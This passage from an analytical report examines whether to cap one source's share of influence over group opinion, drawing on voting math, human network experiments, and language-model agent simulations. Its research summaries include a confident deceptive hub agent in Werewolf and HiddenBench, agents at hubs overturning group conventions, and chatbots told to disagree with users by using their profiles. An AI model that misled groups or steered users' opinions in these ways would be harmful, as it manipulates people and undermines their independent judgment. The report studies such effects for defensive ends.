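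For example, suppose nine people are split into three committees of three. Each committee decides by majority, and the majority of committees decides the outcome. If all three members of one committee are right, but only one member of each of the others is, then five of the nine people are right, yet the group is wrong by two committees to one. If this pattern of right and wrong seats is fixed and people are assigned to seats at random, each person is right 56% of the time and the group is always wrong (derived here). No cap on individual effects would detect the problem. *A law of large numbers for weighted plurality* (Neeman, 2011) extends both halves of the result to votes among more than two options.

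A voter's influence is the probability that changing their vote alone would change the outcome. Their effect is how much more likely an option is to win when they vote for it than when they vote against it. If all voters in a group of three or more copy one AI system that is right 60% of the time, each voter has an influence of zero but an effect of 1. A cap on influence would miss this copying, while a cap on effects would catch it. Effects can also mislead, because someone who always votes for the favourite in the polls has a large effect without changing the outcome.

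Influence shares resemble influence in this sense, since they measure what happens when one starting opinion changes. A cap on shares therefore has to count the AI system as a source. If an inspector counted only the voters, the group that copied the system would pass.

### When nobody can verify the source

The best-share formula requires knowing how accurate the source is. If a source with a typical error of 2 develops a fault or is manipulated, people who rely on its past record will give it far too much influence. The table uses the earlier crowd that is 5 too high and adds a failure in which the source is 50 too high and nobody notices (derived here).

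| Source's share | Typical error in normal use | Error when the source fails |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An average-case comparison weights each column by how often it applies. A 10% cap gives a lower expected squared error than an 86% share if the source fails on more than about 0.9% of questions, or one in 110 (derived here). Below that rate, the cap adds more error on ordinary questions than it prevents when the source fails.

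An inspector could try to estimate the failure rate from questions with known answers. Ruling out a rate of 0.9% with 95% confidence takes about 327 randomly chosen questions with no failures (derived here). Even then, the inspector would learn little about a source that someone manipulates on one important question and leaves alone on the rest. The failure rate may also rise with the source's share of influence, since people gain more by capturing a more influential source, as owners of powerful media have found.

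Worst-case reasoning ignores the failure rate and limits the largest possible error. If the source can be wrong by up to D and the crowd by up to b, the group can be wrong by up to sD + (1 − s)b. When D is larger than b, this is smallest at a share of zero, so worst-case reasoning by itself would exclude the source altogether. A cap above zero is a compromise that accepts some damage from a failure to gain some accuracy the rest of the time. If the group can tolerate an error of at most L, the cap is

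c = (L − b)/(D − b)

With D at 50, b at 5 and L at 10, the cap is 11% (derived here).

The two approaches differ most on questions whose answers nobody learns in time, such as the long-term effects of a policy. With tomorrow's weather, people soon find out how accurate a source is and can adjust how much they rely on it, so a strict cap gives up accuracy for protection they may not need. The worst-case argument also depends on the crowd being less prone to large errors than the source. If the crowd could also be wrong by 50, the largest possible error would be 50 whatever the source's share, and the cap would offer no protection.

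## Experiments with groups of people

Capping one source's share of influence is useful only if people combine opinions roughly as they do in the models, and if a large share does harm in practice. Economists have tested the first condition mostly with yes-or-no puzzles in small networks. In the most direct test of the second, people in groups of 40 made numerical estimates.

### Averaging or careful inference

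The main rival to DeGroot updating is Bayesian updating, in which people work out what evidence lies behind each opinion and avoid counting it twice. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested both models on 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 university students in Mexico City. They put participants in networks of seven and gave everyone a map of their network. They secretly chose one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed. Each person got a private signal that was right with probability 5/7 and guessed which bag had been chosen. Participants then saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

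Participants could pass on only a guess, so DeGroot updating becomes majority rule, in which each person adopts the majority guess from last time among themselves and their neighbours. The researchers looked for situations in which the DeGroot and Bayesian models make different predictions. A group of only Bayesians would never do anything in the table.

| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
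|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group kept a wrong answer that Bayesians would have dropped | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone failed to copy a neighbour who could see everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone had enough information to know the majority of the signals, but still changed their guess | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Someone reacted to a neighbour who could see nothing that they couldn't | 93.1% | 61.4% |

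The villagers behaved much as DeGroot updating predicts, while the students were a mix of DeGroot and Bayesian updaters. The best-fitting model had 10% Bayesians in the villages and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2015), DeGroot updating explained 86% to 88% of the villagers' guesses and Bayesian updating explained 82% when whole games were predicted from the starting signals. The gap is small because the two models usually predict the same guess. When each guess was predicted from what had happened so far, DeGroot updating explained 89% to 94% and Bayesian updating 74%.

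The paper calls the close-knit groups in the first row clans. Each member of a clan has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose three friends all know each other and each knows two outsiders. If all three guess wrong in the same round, each sees three wrong guesses, including their own, and at most two right ones, so they never change their minds. With these signals, all three start out wrong 2.3% of the time (derived here). In simulations of majority rule on 75 Indian village networks, with signals that were right 60% of the time, an average of 20% to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer. This can happen without anyone having a large share of influence, so a cap would not prevent it.

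People who exchange numbers can pass on small changes of opinion, which makes them less likely to get stuck, but they still count evidence twice. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of four exchanged numbers to estimate the average of their starting signals. Participants gave repeated information too much weight in their final estimates.

Other experiments fit DeGroot updating less well. Grimm and Mengel (2018), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, found that DeGroot updating matched more individual decisions than Bayesian updating did, but that each model correctly predicted only about 25% to 30% of the beliefs groups finally agreed on. This is a problem for influence shares because they describe a group's final beliefs. Participants also gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would.

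*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) used larger networks of 18 people, with signals that were right 70% of the time. Participants whose neighbours mostly disagreed with them stuck to their own guess more often than either the DeGroot or the Bayesian model predicts. They were also too slow to copy a neighbour who was clearly better informed. The DeGroot model still did not fit when it was adjusted to give people's own opinions extra weight, and neither did a mixture of DeGroot and Bayesian participants.

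Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the earlier experiments that DeGroot-like rules describe most people better than Bayesian ones. That comparison still seems right, but people appear to be harder to persuade than the simplest DeGroot rule implies. They may also be more careful outside the laboratory. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report evidence from a field experiment with Harvard undergraduates that people "tag" information by saying where it came from, which helps listeners avoid counting it twice.

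### Groups with and without a central person

The most direct test of whether central people make groups less accurate is an experiment that Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to groups of 40. In 13 decentralised groups, everyone had the same number of links to other members. In 13 centralised groups, one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. Members of the remaining eight groups, the controls, worked alone.

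Participants looked at a picture and estimated a quantity, such as the calories in a meal, the coins in a bowl or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in networks then twice saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and revised their own. People in the control groups could also revise twice, but saw nobody else's estimates. Everyone could earn money for an accurate final answer.

The table gives errors in standard deviations of the first estimates, before and after the two revisions.

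| Group | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No significant change | No significant change |
| Decentralised | 0.69 to 0.62 | 0.76 to 0.67 |
| Centralised, all questions | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Centralised, central person pulled towards the truth | 0.56 to 0.32 | 0.70 to 0.36 |
| Centralised, central person pulled away from the truth | Rose by 19% | Rose by 32% |

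A central person could improve the group's estimate without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further from the truth than the group but still pulls the mean up toward it, while one who says 70 pulls the mean away. The gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's mean correlated at 0.92 with the change in that mean.

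Becker's figures allow a rough estimate of the central person's share. The centralised networks had about 5% of all possible links, which matches a group of 40 in which one person is linked to everyone else and there are no other links. Becker's estimates suggest that people kept about 74% of their own opinion in each revision. The central person's first estimate would then make up 39% of the group's average after two revisions, compared with 2.5% for each person in a decentralised group (derived here).

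With a share that large, theory predicts a loss of accuracy, yet the average error across all the centralised groups did not reliably change. The choice of error measure may explain why. Suppose a group's mean is 0.69 from the truth, and the central person's estimate is a random draw around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the central person a 39% share raises the average absolute error only to 0.70, a change too small to detect with 13 groups. The average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, rises by about a third (derived here). A cap would therefore do more to prevent occasional large errors than to improve a typical estimate.

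### Why discussion helped the decentralised groups

Averaging alone should leave the mean of a decentralised group unchanged, but the mean improved because people with worse first estimates revised them more. Averaging explains part of this difference, since inaccurate people also tend to be further from their neighbours' average. After adjusting for that distance, Becker still found a correlation of 0.25 between a person's error and the size of their revision. More accurate people effectively gave themselves more weight and so gained influence. Tian and colleagues proved that discussion helps under this condition.

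The stronger this tendency was in a decentralised group, the more the group's mean estimate improved. In centralised groups the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, because the central person's estimate mattered much more. When one person has a large share of the influence, a group can therefore lose the benefit of its members knowing roughly how reliable they are.

The same data show how hard it is to calculate a long-run share from a short experiment. At the first revision, a person's current opinion is also their starting opinion, so keeping 74% of it could mean either DeGroot updating with a large weight on oneself or the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a susceptibility of 0.26. Suppose a chatbot that never changes its answer receives a tenth of the weight that people give to others (derived here).

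| Model | Chatbot's share after two revisions | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot, 74% weight on oneself | 5.1% | 100% |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, susceptibility 0.26 | 3.2% | 3.4% |

Under a cap of 10%, the chatbot would pass in one model and fail in the other, although the two are hard to tell apart after two revisions. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* gives weak evidence for the second. In its groups of six, the median individual error on one task fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision, but only to 9.8 after the next. Errors would level off this early if people kept returning to their first estimate, but also if they became less willing to revise.

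### The opposite result from Lorenz and colleagues

In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. As Becker describes the experiment, groups of 12 answered factual questions and revised their estimates several times, with or without seeing each other's answers. Seeing the answers brought people's estimates closer together but did not make the group's mean more accurate.

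Part of the disagreement is about whose accuracy counts. For any set of estimates,

(error of the mean)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

If the estimates move closer together and the error of the mean stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. Farrell reanalysed the data from the 2011 experiment and found that this had happened. In Becker's decentralised groups, the average individual error fell by 23%, while the error of the mean fell by 10%.

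The two experiments also differ on whether the group as a whole improved. Becker argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect an improvement, and supports this with simulations based on its data. The simulations also suggest that discussion helps larger groups more. This plausibly explains why Lorenz and colleagues found no gain, though it doesn't prove that their groups improved.

The kind of question may matter too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes some of the conflict between studies to differences in how people's first estimates are distributed. Suppose five people guess 50, 60, 70, 120 and 200. Three of the five guesses are below the mean of 100, so a randomly chosen central person will usually pull the group down. That moves the group towards the truth if the truth is 70, but away from it if the truth is 130 (derived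 here). Central people could therefore look helpful in an experiment with one kind of question and harmful in an experiment with another.

Lorenz and colleagues were still right to worry about the loss of diversity. In Becker's decentralised groups, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, much more than the error of the mean. The mean was 0.69 standard deviations from the truth before discussion and about 1.09 afterwards, measured in the new, smaller standard deviation (derived here). An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have been more misled after discussion, even though the mean had become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* raises the same concern about biased crowds, which can appear to agree on a value far from the truth.

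### Influence from speaking early

People can also gain influence by speaking first. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) studied sequences of 40 people who each guessed once which of two possibilities was true. Everyone had a private signal and could see some of the earlier guesses. They had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones, so the last person saw about 10 guesses in a sparse network and about 29 in a dense one.

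The researchers ran 130 sequences of each kind. In the sparse networks, the last eight people were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no one else's guess. In the dense networks, they were right only 5.7% more often, despite having about three times as many guesses to learn from.

Dasaratha and He attribute this to people not noticing how much earlier guesses depend on one another. Suppose everyone sees all earlier opinions, treats them as independent evidence and adds them to their own. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth person counts it four times. From the second person on, the first person's evidence makes up half of the total, and the effective number of sources never exceeds 3, however long the sequence becomes (derived here). Counting only how many people listened to each source would not reveal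 this concentration, because the second person has almost as many listeners as the first but only half as much influence.

Seeing more guesses isn't always harmful. Early guessers did better in the dense networks, and accuracy averaged over all 40 people did not differ significantly between dense and sparse networks. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reports that extra observations improve guesses when those observations do not share common social information. People also seem to reason better in simple settings. Dasaratha and He cite a laboratory study in which participants who could see every earlier guess behaved more like Bayesians, while participants in a more complicated network made the naive mistake more often.

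### When everyone knows who is central

Becker's participants did not know what their network looked like, so they could not defer to the central person or discount what that person said. Participants in Agranov and colleagues' experiments could see the whole network. Groups with one person linked to everyone did about as well as fully connected groups when correct signals only slightly outnumbered wrong ones, but they did not improve as the number of correct signals grew.

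One reason was that central people whose own signal disagreed with the majority often stuck to it. The other was that people did not copy the central person often enough. To separate these problems, the researchers took a network in which one person had links to all 17 others and gave that person no signal, which everyone knew. This change eliminated more than 70% of the mistakes that central people had made when their own signal was in the minority, and others copied them more.

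The central person lost almost nothing by giving up the signal. Someone who follows the majority of 17 signals, each right 70% of the time, is right 96% of the time. An eighteenth signal would not raise this figure, because it could at most turn a majority of one into a tie (derived here).

This result complicates the case for a cap. The groups did badly partly because the central person's own signal counted for too much, and partly because people put too little trust in that person's summary of everyone else's signals. Capping people's reliance on the central person would have made the second problem worse. A source that mainly passes on other people's information, like the aggregator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, may need a different limit from one that adds its own opinions.

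Choi and colleagues saw royal-family networks reach a wrong consensus, which is stronger evidence that well-connected people can lead a group astray. Each network had 40 participants, and networks divided into communities were more likely to keep disagreeing. Both results match DeGroot updating, so the model may predict which networks fail even when it describes individual guesses imperfectly.

### From a central participant to a source with millions of users

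Becker's experiment compared a share of roughly 39% with shares of 2.5%. It therefore supports limiting very large shares, but cannot show whether a cap should be 5%, 10% or 30%. Becker's simulations, which cover the range in between, suggest that a little centralisation does no harm and that the group follows the central person more closely as centralisation increases. A group of 40 is too small to test what happens when every share is tiny, because the largest share is always at least 2.5%.

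The central participants were also ordinary people, who knew no more than the others on average and revised their estimates after hearing from them. A chatbot does not revise its estimates after hearing from its users, and it may be much better informed than they are. Users also know they are consulting a chatbot, which could make them trust its estimate more or less than a stranger's.

The tasks were unusual too. In Becker's experiment, participants had about a minute for each estimate and were paid for accuracy, and the researchers knew the correct answers. Disputes about policy often have no agreed answer, and people may care more about belonging to a group than about being right. Becker cites an experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they were anonymous, so conversations with friends and colleagues may involve more social pressure than these networks did.

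The biggest difference is that each centralised group had its own central person. Some of them helped and others did harm, so their errors partly cancelled across the 13 groups. If all the groups relied on one AI system for the same question, its error would move every group in the same direction. If that system had a 39% share of influence and its errors were as large as an ordinary participant's, it would typically shift the average of the 13 groups by 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for 13 separate central people (derived here).

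## Experiments and simulations with language models

Researchers can also run network experiments on language-model agents, which are easier to control than people. The agents exchange messages and revise their answers. Because developers increasingly run agents in teams, the results are also relevant to how agents behave in practice.

### Exposure and realised influence

In the models so far, people take in everything that reaches them. A language-model agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so most of the messages sent to it may have no effect. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish exposure (how much of a source's output reaches an agent) from realised influence (the direct weight the source gets).

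They calculate realised influence in two steps. First, they multiply agent i's exposure to source j by the source's prominence, a score that resembles PageRank and depends on who is exposed to whom. This gives a score sᵢⱼ. The direct weight is then

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/τ) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/τ)

where τ is the attention width. At a width of 1, weights are proportional to scores. A narrow width gives nearly all the weight to the top source, while a wide one spreads it almost evenly. The table shows the weights for an agent whose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (derived here).

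| Attention width | First source | Second source | Third source | Messages shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3 |
| 10 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 3 |

The software that runs the discussion adds messages to an agent's prompt, starting with the highest-weighted source, until they cover 90% of the weight, and leaves out the rest. The researchers therefore choose the attention width, and the experiments do not measure how selectively a language model uses the messages in its prompt.

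### When the effective number of sources cannot exceed 8

Suppose one agent, the hub, is the top source for everyone else, and the hub's own top source is some other agent. Let e be the largest fraction of attention that any agent gives to sources other than its favourite. Agents outside this pair then receive at most e of anyone's attention, so by the share equation their joint influence share is at most e. The pair holds at least 1 − e. Two shares that add up to 1 − e have squares that add up to at least (1 − e)²/2, so the effective number of sources is at most

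2 / (1 − e)²

This is 8 when e is a half and approaches 2 as attention narrows. The formula does not include population size.

Population size can still affect how narrow attention has to be. If the top source always scores at least twice as high as the next one, the limit of 8 is guaranteed at attention widths up to 0.18 when agents have 24 sources each, but only up to 0.05 when they have a million (derived here). The theorem also applies only when there is a single dominant pair. In simulations with 12 agents, Liu and colleagues found an effective number of about 3 under narrow attention in networks with a strong hub, and the full 12 in a network where every agent had the same number of links.

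Wide attention does not always make a crowd wise. If links run both ways, the effective number of sources approaches (Σd)²/Σd² as attention widens, where d is each agent's number of links. This equals the number of agents only if every agent has the same number of links. In a very large star network, it is only 9 (derived here), because the hub appears in every prompt.

### Putting a price on attention

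Each agent's weights add up to 1, but this doesn't limit the total weight a source receives from all agents. Liu and colleagues limit that total with prices. Every source starts at a price of 1. In each round, agents divide each source's weight by its price and rescale their weights to add up to 1 again. The method then multiplies each source's price by the total weight it now receives, which raises the prices of popular sources and lowers those of neglected ones. Prices stop changing once every source receives a total weight of exactly 1.

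Suppose A gives itself a weight of 0.6 and gives B and C 0.2 each, while B and C each give A 0.8 and give themselves and each other 0.1. A receives 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2, and B and C receive 0.4 each. These totals are their prices. Dividing B's weights by these prices gives 0.8/2.2 = 0.364 for A and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 each for B and C, which rescale to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. These figures and the table were derived for this report.

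| | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C | A's influence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pricing | 2.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% |
| After one price change | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 35% |
| After two price changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |

Equal totals produce equal shares because a share of 1/n for everyone then satisfies the share equation. Liu and colleagues prove that everyone's starting opinion also counts equally after any number of rounds, provided all agents have the same susceptibility. A variant of the rule gives better-informed agents larger shares, but using it requires knowing how accurate each agent is.

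The rule heavily penalizes a source that never revises its opinion, which matters to anyone who wants to use the rule to enforce a cap. A chatbot like this gives itself a weight of 1, which uses up its whole allowance before anyone else reads it. If prices kept adjusting, everyone else's weight on the chatbot would shrink to zero (derived here).

### A confident, wrong agent at the hub

Liu and colleagues tested narrow attention and pricing mainly on copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. In HiddenBench, a set of group puzzles, each agent has a clue that the others lack. One puzzle asks where a team should shelter after a chemical spill. The official shelter looks best, but one agent knows that its only road has washed out, another knows that a toxic cloud is heading for the second shelter, and a third knows that the remaining shelter has a working radio. An agent without a clue of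 its own chose the unreachable official shelter when it saw only the hub's message, but chose the right shelter when it saw all three clues.

In the main HiddenBench experiment, 24 agents talked for five rounds. The agent at the hub always gave the same wrong answer and read nobody else's messages. In the other experiment, 16 agents played four rounds of Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. Each villager had one true alibi, and the werewolf sat at the hub and accused an innocent player.

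In the paper's main results, widening attention from 0.1 to 10 raised accuracy by 0.64 on HiddenBench and 0.61 on Werewolf. Its breakdown by group size gives slightly different figures, with accuracy rising from 0.05 to 0.77 for 24 agents on HiddenBench and from 0 to 0.59 for 16 agents on Werewolf. With narrow attention and one price change per round, accuracy rose during the discussion from 0.10 to 0.61 on HiddenBench, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 on Werewolf. Adjusting prices fully in every round would have raised accuracy on Werewolf to only 0.24.

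A comparison with groups that had no misleading agent helps explain the difference. In the table, the HiddenBench groups had eight agents and several price changes per round, while the Werewolf groups had 16 agents and one price change per round.

| Accuracy | HiddenBench, narrow | HiddenBench, wide | Werewolf, narrow | Werewolf, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hub | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
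| Misleading hub, with prices | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Hub does not mislead | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

In Werewolf, pricing worked about as well as removing the deception. Most of the remaining loss came from narrow attention, because agents who see few alibis can't work out who is lying. When attention was wide, the deception did no measurable harm, even though the hub was as confident as before.

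Pricing reduced accuracy on HiddenBench when attention was already spread widely. It reduced accuracy more in a six-player version of Werewolf, from 0.87 to 0.48. A regulator who imposed equal attention on a group that already shared information well could therefore make the group less accurate.

These experiments do not test the theorem directly. The theorem assumes a hub that listens to someone, but the HiddenBench hub was stubborn, so under DeGroot updating it would eventually have all the influence at any attention width. If 24 agents divided their attention evenly, the hub would have 19% of the influence after five rounds (derived here). The groups also combined clues into an answer that few or none of their members had at the start, which averaging cannot do. Much of the gain from wide attention came from letting evidence through, which influence shares don't measure.

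The effect also depends on the task and the model. In a debate task where agents kept their own answers and no single hub dominated, wide attention raised accuracy by only 0.07. With Llama-3.1-8B on HiddenBench, it raised accuracy from 0.02 to 0.27 when the group was being misled, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.33 when it was not. The drop apparently occurred because this weaker model handled long prompts poorly. A stronger model might be less easily misled by a confident hub, but it still could not use clues it never received.

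Hubs can also be useful. In a task where neighbouring agents had to choose different colours, Liu and colleagues mixed two stronger agents with many weaker ones. Putting the stronger agents at the best-connected positions instead of the edge prevented 1.5 conflicts in groups of eight and 10.6 in groups of 50. The same positions help an attacker. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studied agents that had agreed on a name for something and then met a minority committed to another name. A minority at the hubs often needed fewer members to overturn the convention than one placed at random, and never needed more.

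### How well the linear model fits

Influence shares describe model agents only if the agents roughly average what they read. To test this, Liu and colleagues had agents in a network with a wrong leader at its centre estimate a number from noisy private signals. They compared each group's final estimate with the influence-weighted average of its starting signals. The final estimate rose by 0.88 for each rise of 1 in the weighted average. The weighted average explained 74% of the variation in final estimates (R² = 0.74), compared with 28% for a plain average.

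This good fit holds under limited conditions. The answers were numbers, the models were small, and the theory requires agents to keep some weight on their starting opinion, as in Friedkin–Johnsen updating. Some agents were explicitly instructed to do so. The researchers also estimated each agent's susceptibility from the same run they used to check the theory. They proved a limit on how far agents could deviate from the linear model. All 254 runs stayed within it, but it was tight only for the 89 runs with the explicit instruction. The limit does not apply to HiddenBench or Werewolf.

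Other tests give mixed results. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both models to 20 rounds of discussion. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot updating closely, while Mistral Large fitted worst. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families move outside the range of the starting opinions, as if something other than their first answer were influencing them. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also reports biases that do not depend on the starting opinions. If all the agents share such a bias, it acts like a stubborn source missing from the influence network, so adding up the visible shares would not detect it.

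### Simulated people who consult a chatbot

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) used three language models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) to play both the people and the chatbot. They ran 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. The simulated people rated each statement from 1 to 5, talked to one another and to the chatbot for seven rounds, and remembered their last four exchanges.

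The table shows how far the average final rating differed from that of groups without a chatbot. Mixed groups had people with different backgrounds, and like-minded groups had very similar people.

| Chatbot's instructions | Mixed groups | Like-minded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Be neutral | 0.069 | 0.123 |
| Disagree with the user | 0.123 | 0.128 |
| Disagree, using the user's profile | 0.211 | Larger than without the profile |

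The largest shift in mixed groups, 0.211, is about 5% of the scale's full range (calculated for this report). A chatbot that took sides was more influential when it had information about the user's background, such as their religion, but not when it had only the user's answer.

The smallest figures are hard to interpret because the measure ignores direction. Two sets of discussions without a chatbot would also differ by chance, and absolute differences don't cancel out. If chance moves each group's rating by about 0.5, the averages of two sets of 50 groups typically differ by 0.08 (derived here), which is more than the neutral chatbot's effect in mixed groups. The gaps between instructions are better evidence, since chance should affect the figure for each instruction about equally.

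Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded groups drift towards extreme ratings, which gives a neutral chatbot more room to pull them back. The difference between the two kinds of group may therefore not mean that like-minded people trusted the chatbot more. With a 10% influence share, a chatbot at 3 would move a group at 4.5 by 0.15 but a group at 3.5 by only 0.05 (derived here). An inspector can't infer a chatbot's share from the size of a shift without knowing how far the group's opinion was from the chatbot's.

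Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the effect of AI-edited posts on opinions in a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million links. The simulated users changed their opinions according to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Only the edits involved a language model, and they were modelled on how Gemma 3 had rewritten real posts. When 60% of users had their posts on abortion edited, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times as much as a single round of edits would have moved it.

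This amplification depends heavily on susceptibility. In the simplest version of their model, it is a/(1 − a(1 − β)), where a is susceptibility and β is the fraction by which each edit shifts a post. For small edits, the amplification is nearly 9 at a susceptibility of 0.9 and nearly 1 at 0.5. At 0.26, the value that fits Becker's participants, the final shift would be about a third of the initial one (derived here). People may be more open to persuasion on some political topics than when they count coins, but the simulation cannot show how much more.

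The context that Grok added to posts on X supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that about 20 of those points came from a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives.

### Discussion among different models and among copies

Language models can also make one another more accurate. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) into groups of three. Each model first answered alone, and the group then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a joint answer. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, judge 100 research papers, detect sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup.

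Mixed groups improved on the average of their members' first answers in all four tasks. For the jars, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, which means the typical estimate went from being off by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5 (derived here). Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them talk also helped, but less. On the World Cup, the discussion groups were about as accurate as a real-money betting market, although they had no information from the previous year.

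Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in either task where the researchers tried them. Copies tend to make the same mistakes and have few different reasons to offer.

In three of the four tasks, however, the most accurate model's own answers were better than the mixed group's. Gemini was best on the jars and the World Cup, and Claude was best on the papers, but Gemini was worst at detecting sabotage. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that a mixed group is useful when nobody knows in advance which model to trust, which is also when a cap is easiest to justify.

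Copies of a model can also gain influence together without any of them standing out. Chen and colleagues had people and agents describe an abstract shape. In one group, agents made up a third of the members but supplied 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions. The agents had started with very similar descriptions because they all ran on the same model. In a group of 24, eight agents would each have supplied about 7.6% of the words (derived here). If influence were measured by word share, every agent would meet a 10% cap, even though one model had supplied most of the group's words. A cap therefore has to count all copies of a model as one source.

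### Simulated people agree too readily

Simulations are useful for finding mechanisms to look for in experiments and rules that fail even under favourable conditions. They are much less reliable for estimating how strongly real people influence one another.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared simulated discussions with real ones in which people had solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replayed 100 of the human groups with agents based on a DeepSeek model, giving each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated ones, or 95.6% when the model used its reasoning mode.

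Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. *DEBATE* (2025) found that simulated people also moved towards agreement more than real people did on matters of opinion. In 20 groups, disagreement between private opinions fell by 0.33 among simulated people and by 0.11 among real ones.

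The choice of model can determine the result. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and their standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the convergence wasn't social. When Claude Opus 5 agents answered the same survey repeatedly without hearing from anyone, the standard deviation fell to 0.14, about as far as it did with discussion. Without this comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole change to influence.

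These differences could seriously distort an estimate of a chatbot's influence share. The study that fitted both updating models to discussions found average susceptibilities above 0.8 for language-model agents. A chatbot with a direct weight of 0.1 has a long-run share of 29% at a susceptibility of 0.8 (calculated for this report), compared with 3.4% at the susceptibility that fits Becker's participants. A simulated population could therefore fail a 10% cap that the real population would easily meet.

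## Measured shares and legal caps, from broadcasters to chatbots

Surveys of where people get their news provide the closest thing to a measured influence share for a whole country. Economists use these surveys to estimate each media company's share of public attention, and several governments have tried to limit similar figures by law.

### Attention shares

Most media statistics cover one platform at a time, such as newspaper circulation or television ratings. The economist Andrea Prat starts from individual people instead. If person i spends hᵢₛ hours a week on news from source s and Hᵢ hours on news in total, the source has a fraction hᵢₛ/Hᵢ of that person's attention. Its attention share is the average of this fraction over all N people:

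Aₛ = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢₛ/Hᵢ

In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Prat illustrates the measure with an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million watch an hour of news a week on one channel, TV1, and follow no other news source. Five million spend an hour on a second channel, TV2, and an hour on a newspaper. The last five million spend an hour each on TV2, another newspaper and two online sources.

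| Source | Audience | Share of its platform's audience | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| TV2 | 10 million | 50% | 18.75% |
| Newspaper 1 | 5 million | 50% | 12.5% |
| Newspaper 2 | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |
| Each online source | 5 million | 50% | 6.25% |

Half the population hears only from TV1, while TV2's viewers can compare it with other sources. Ratings and circulation figures would not show this imbalance, because the two sources have equal audiences on every platform.

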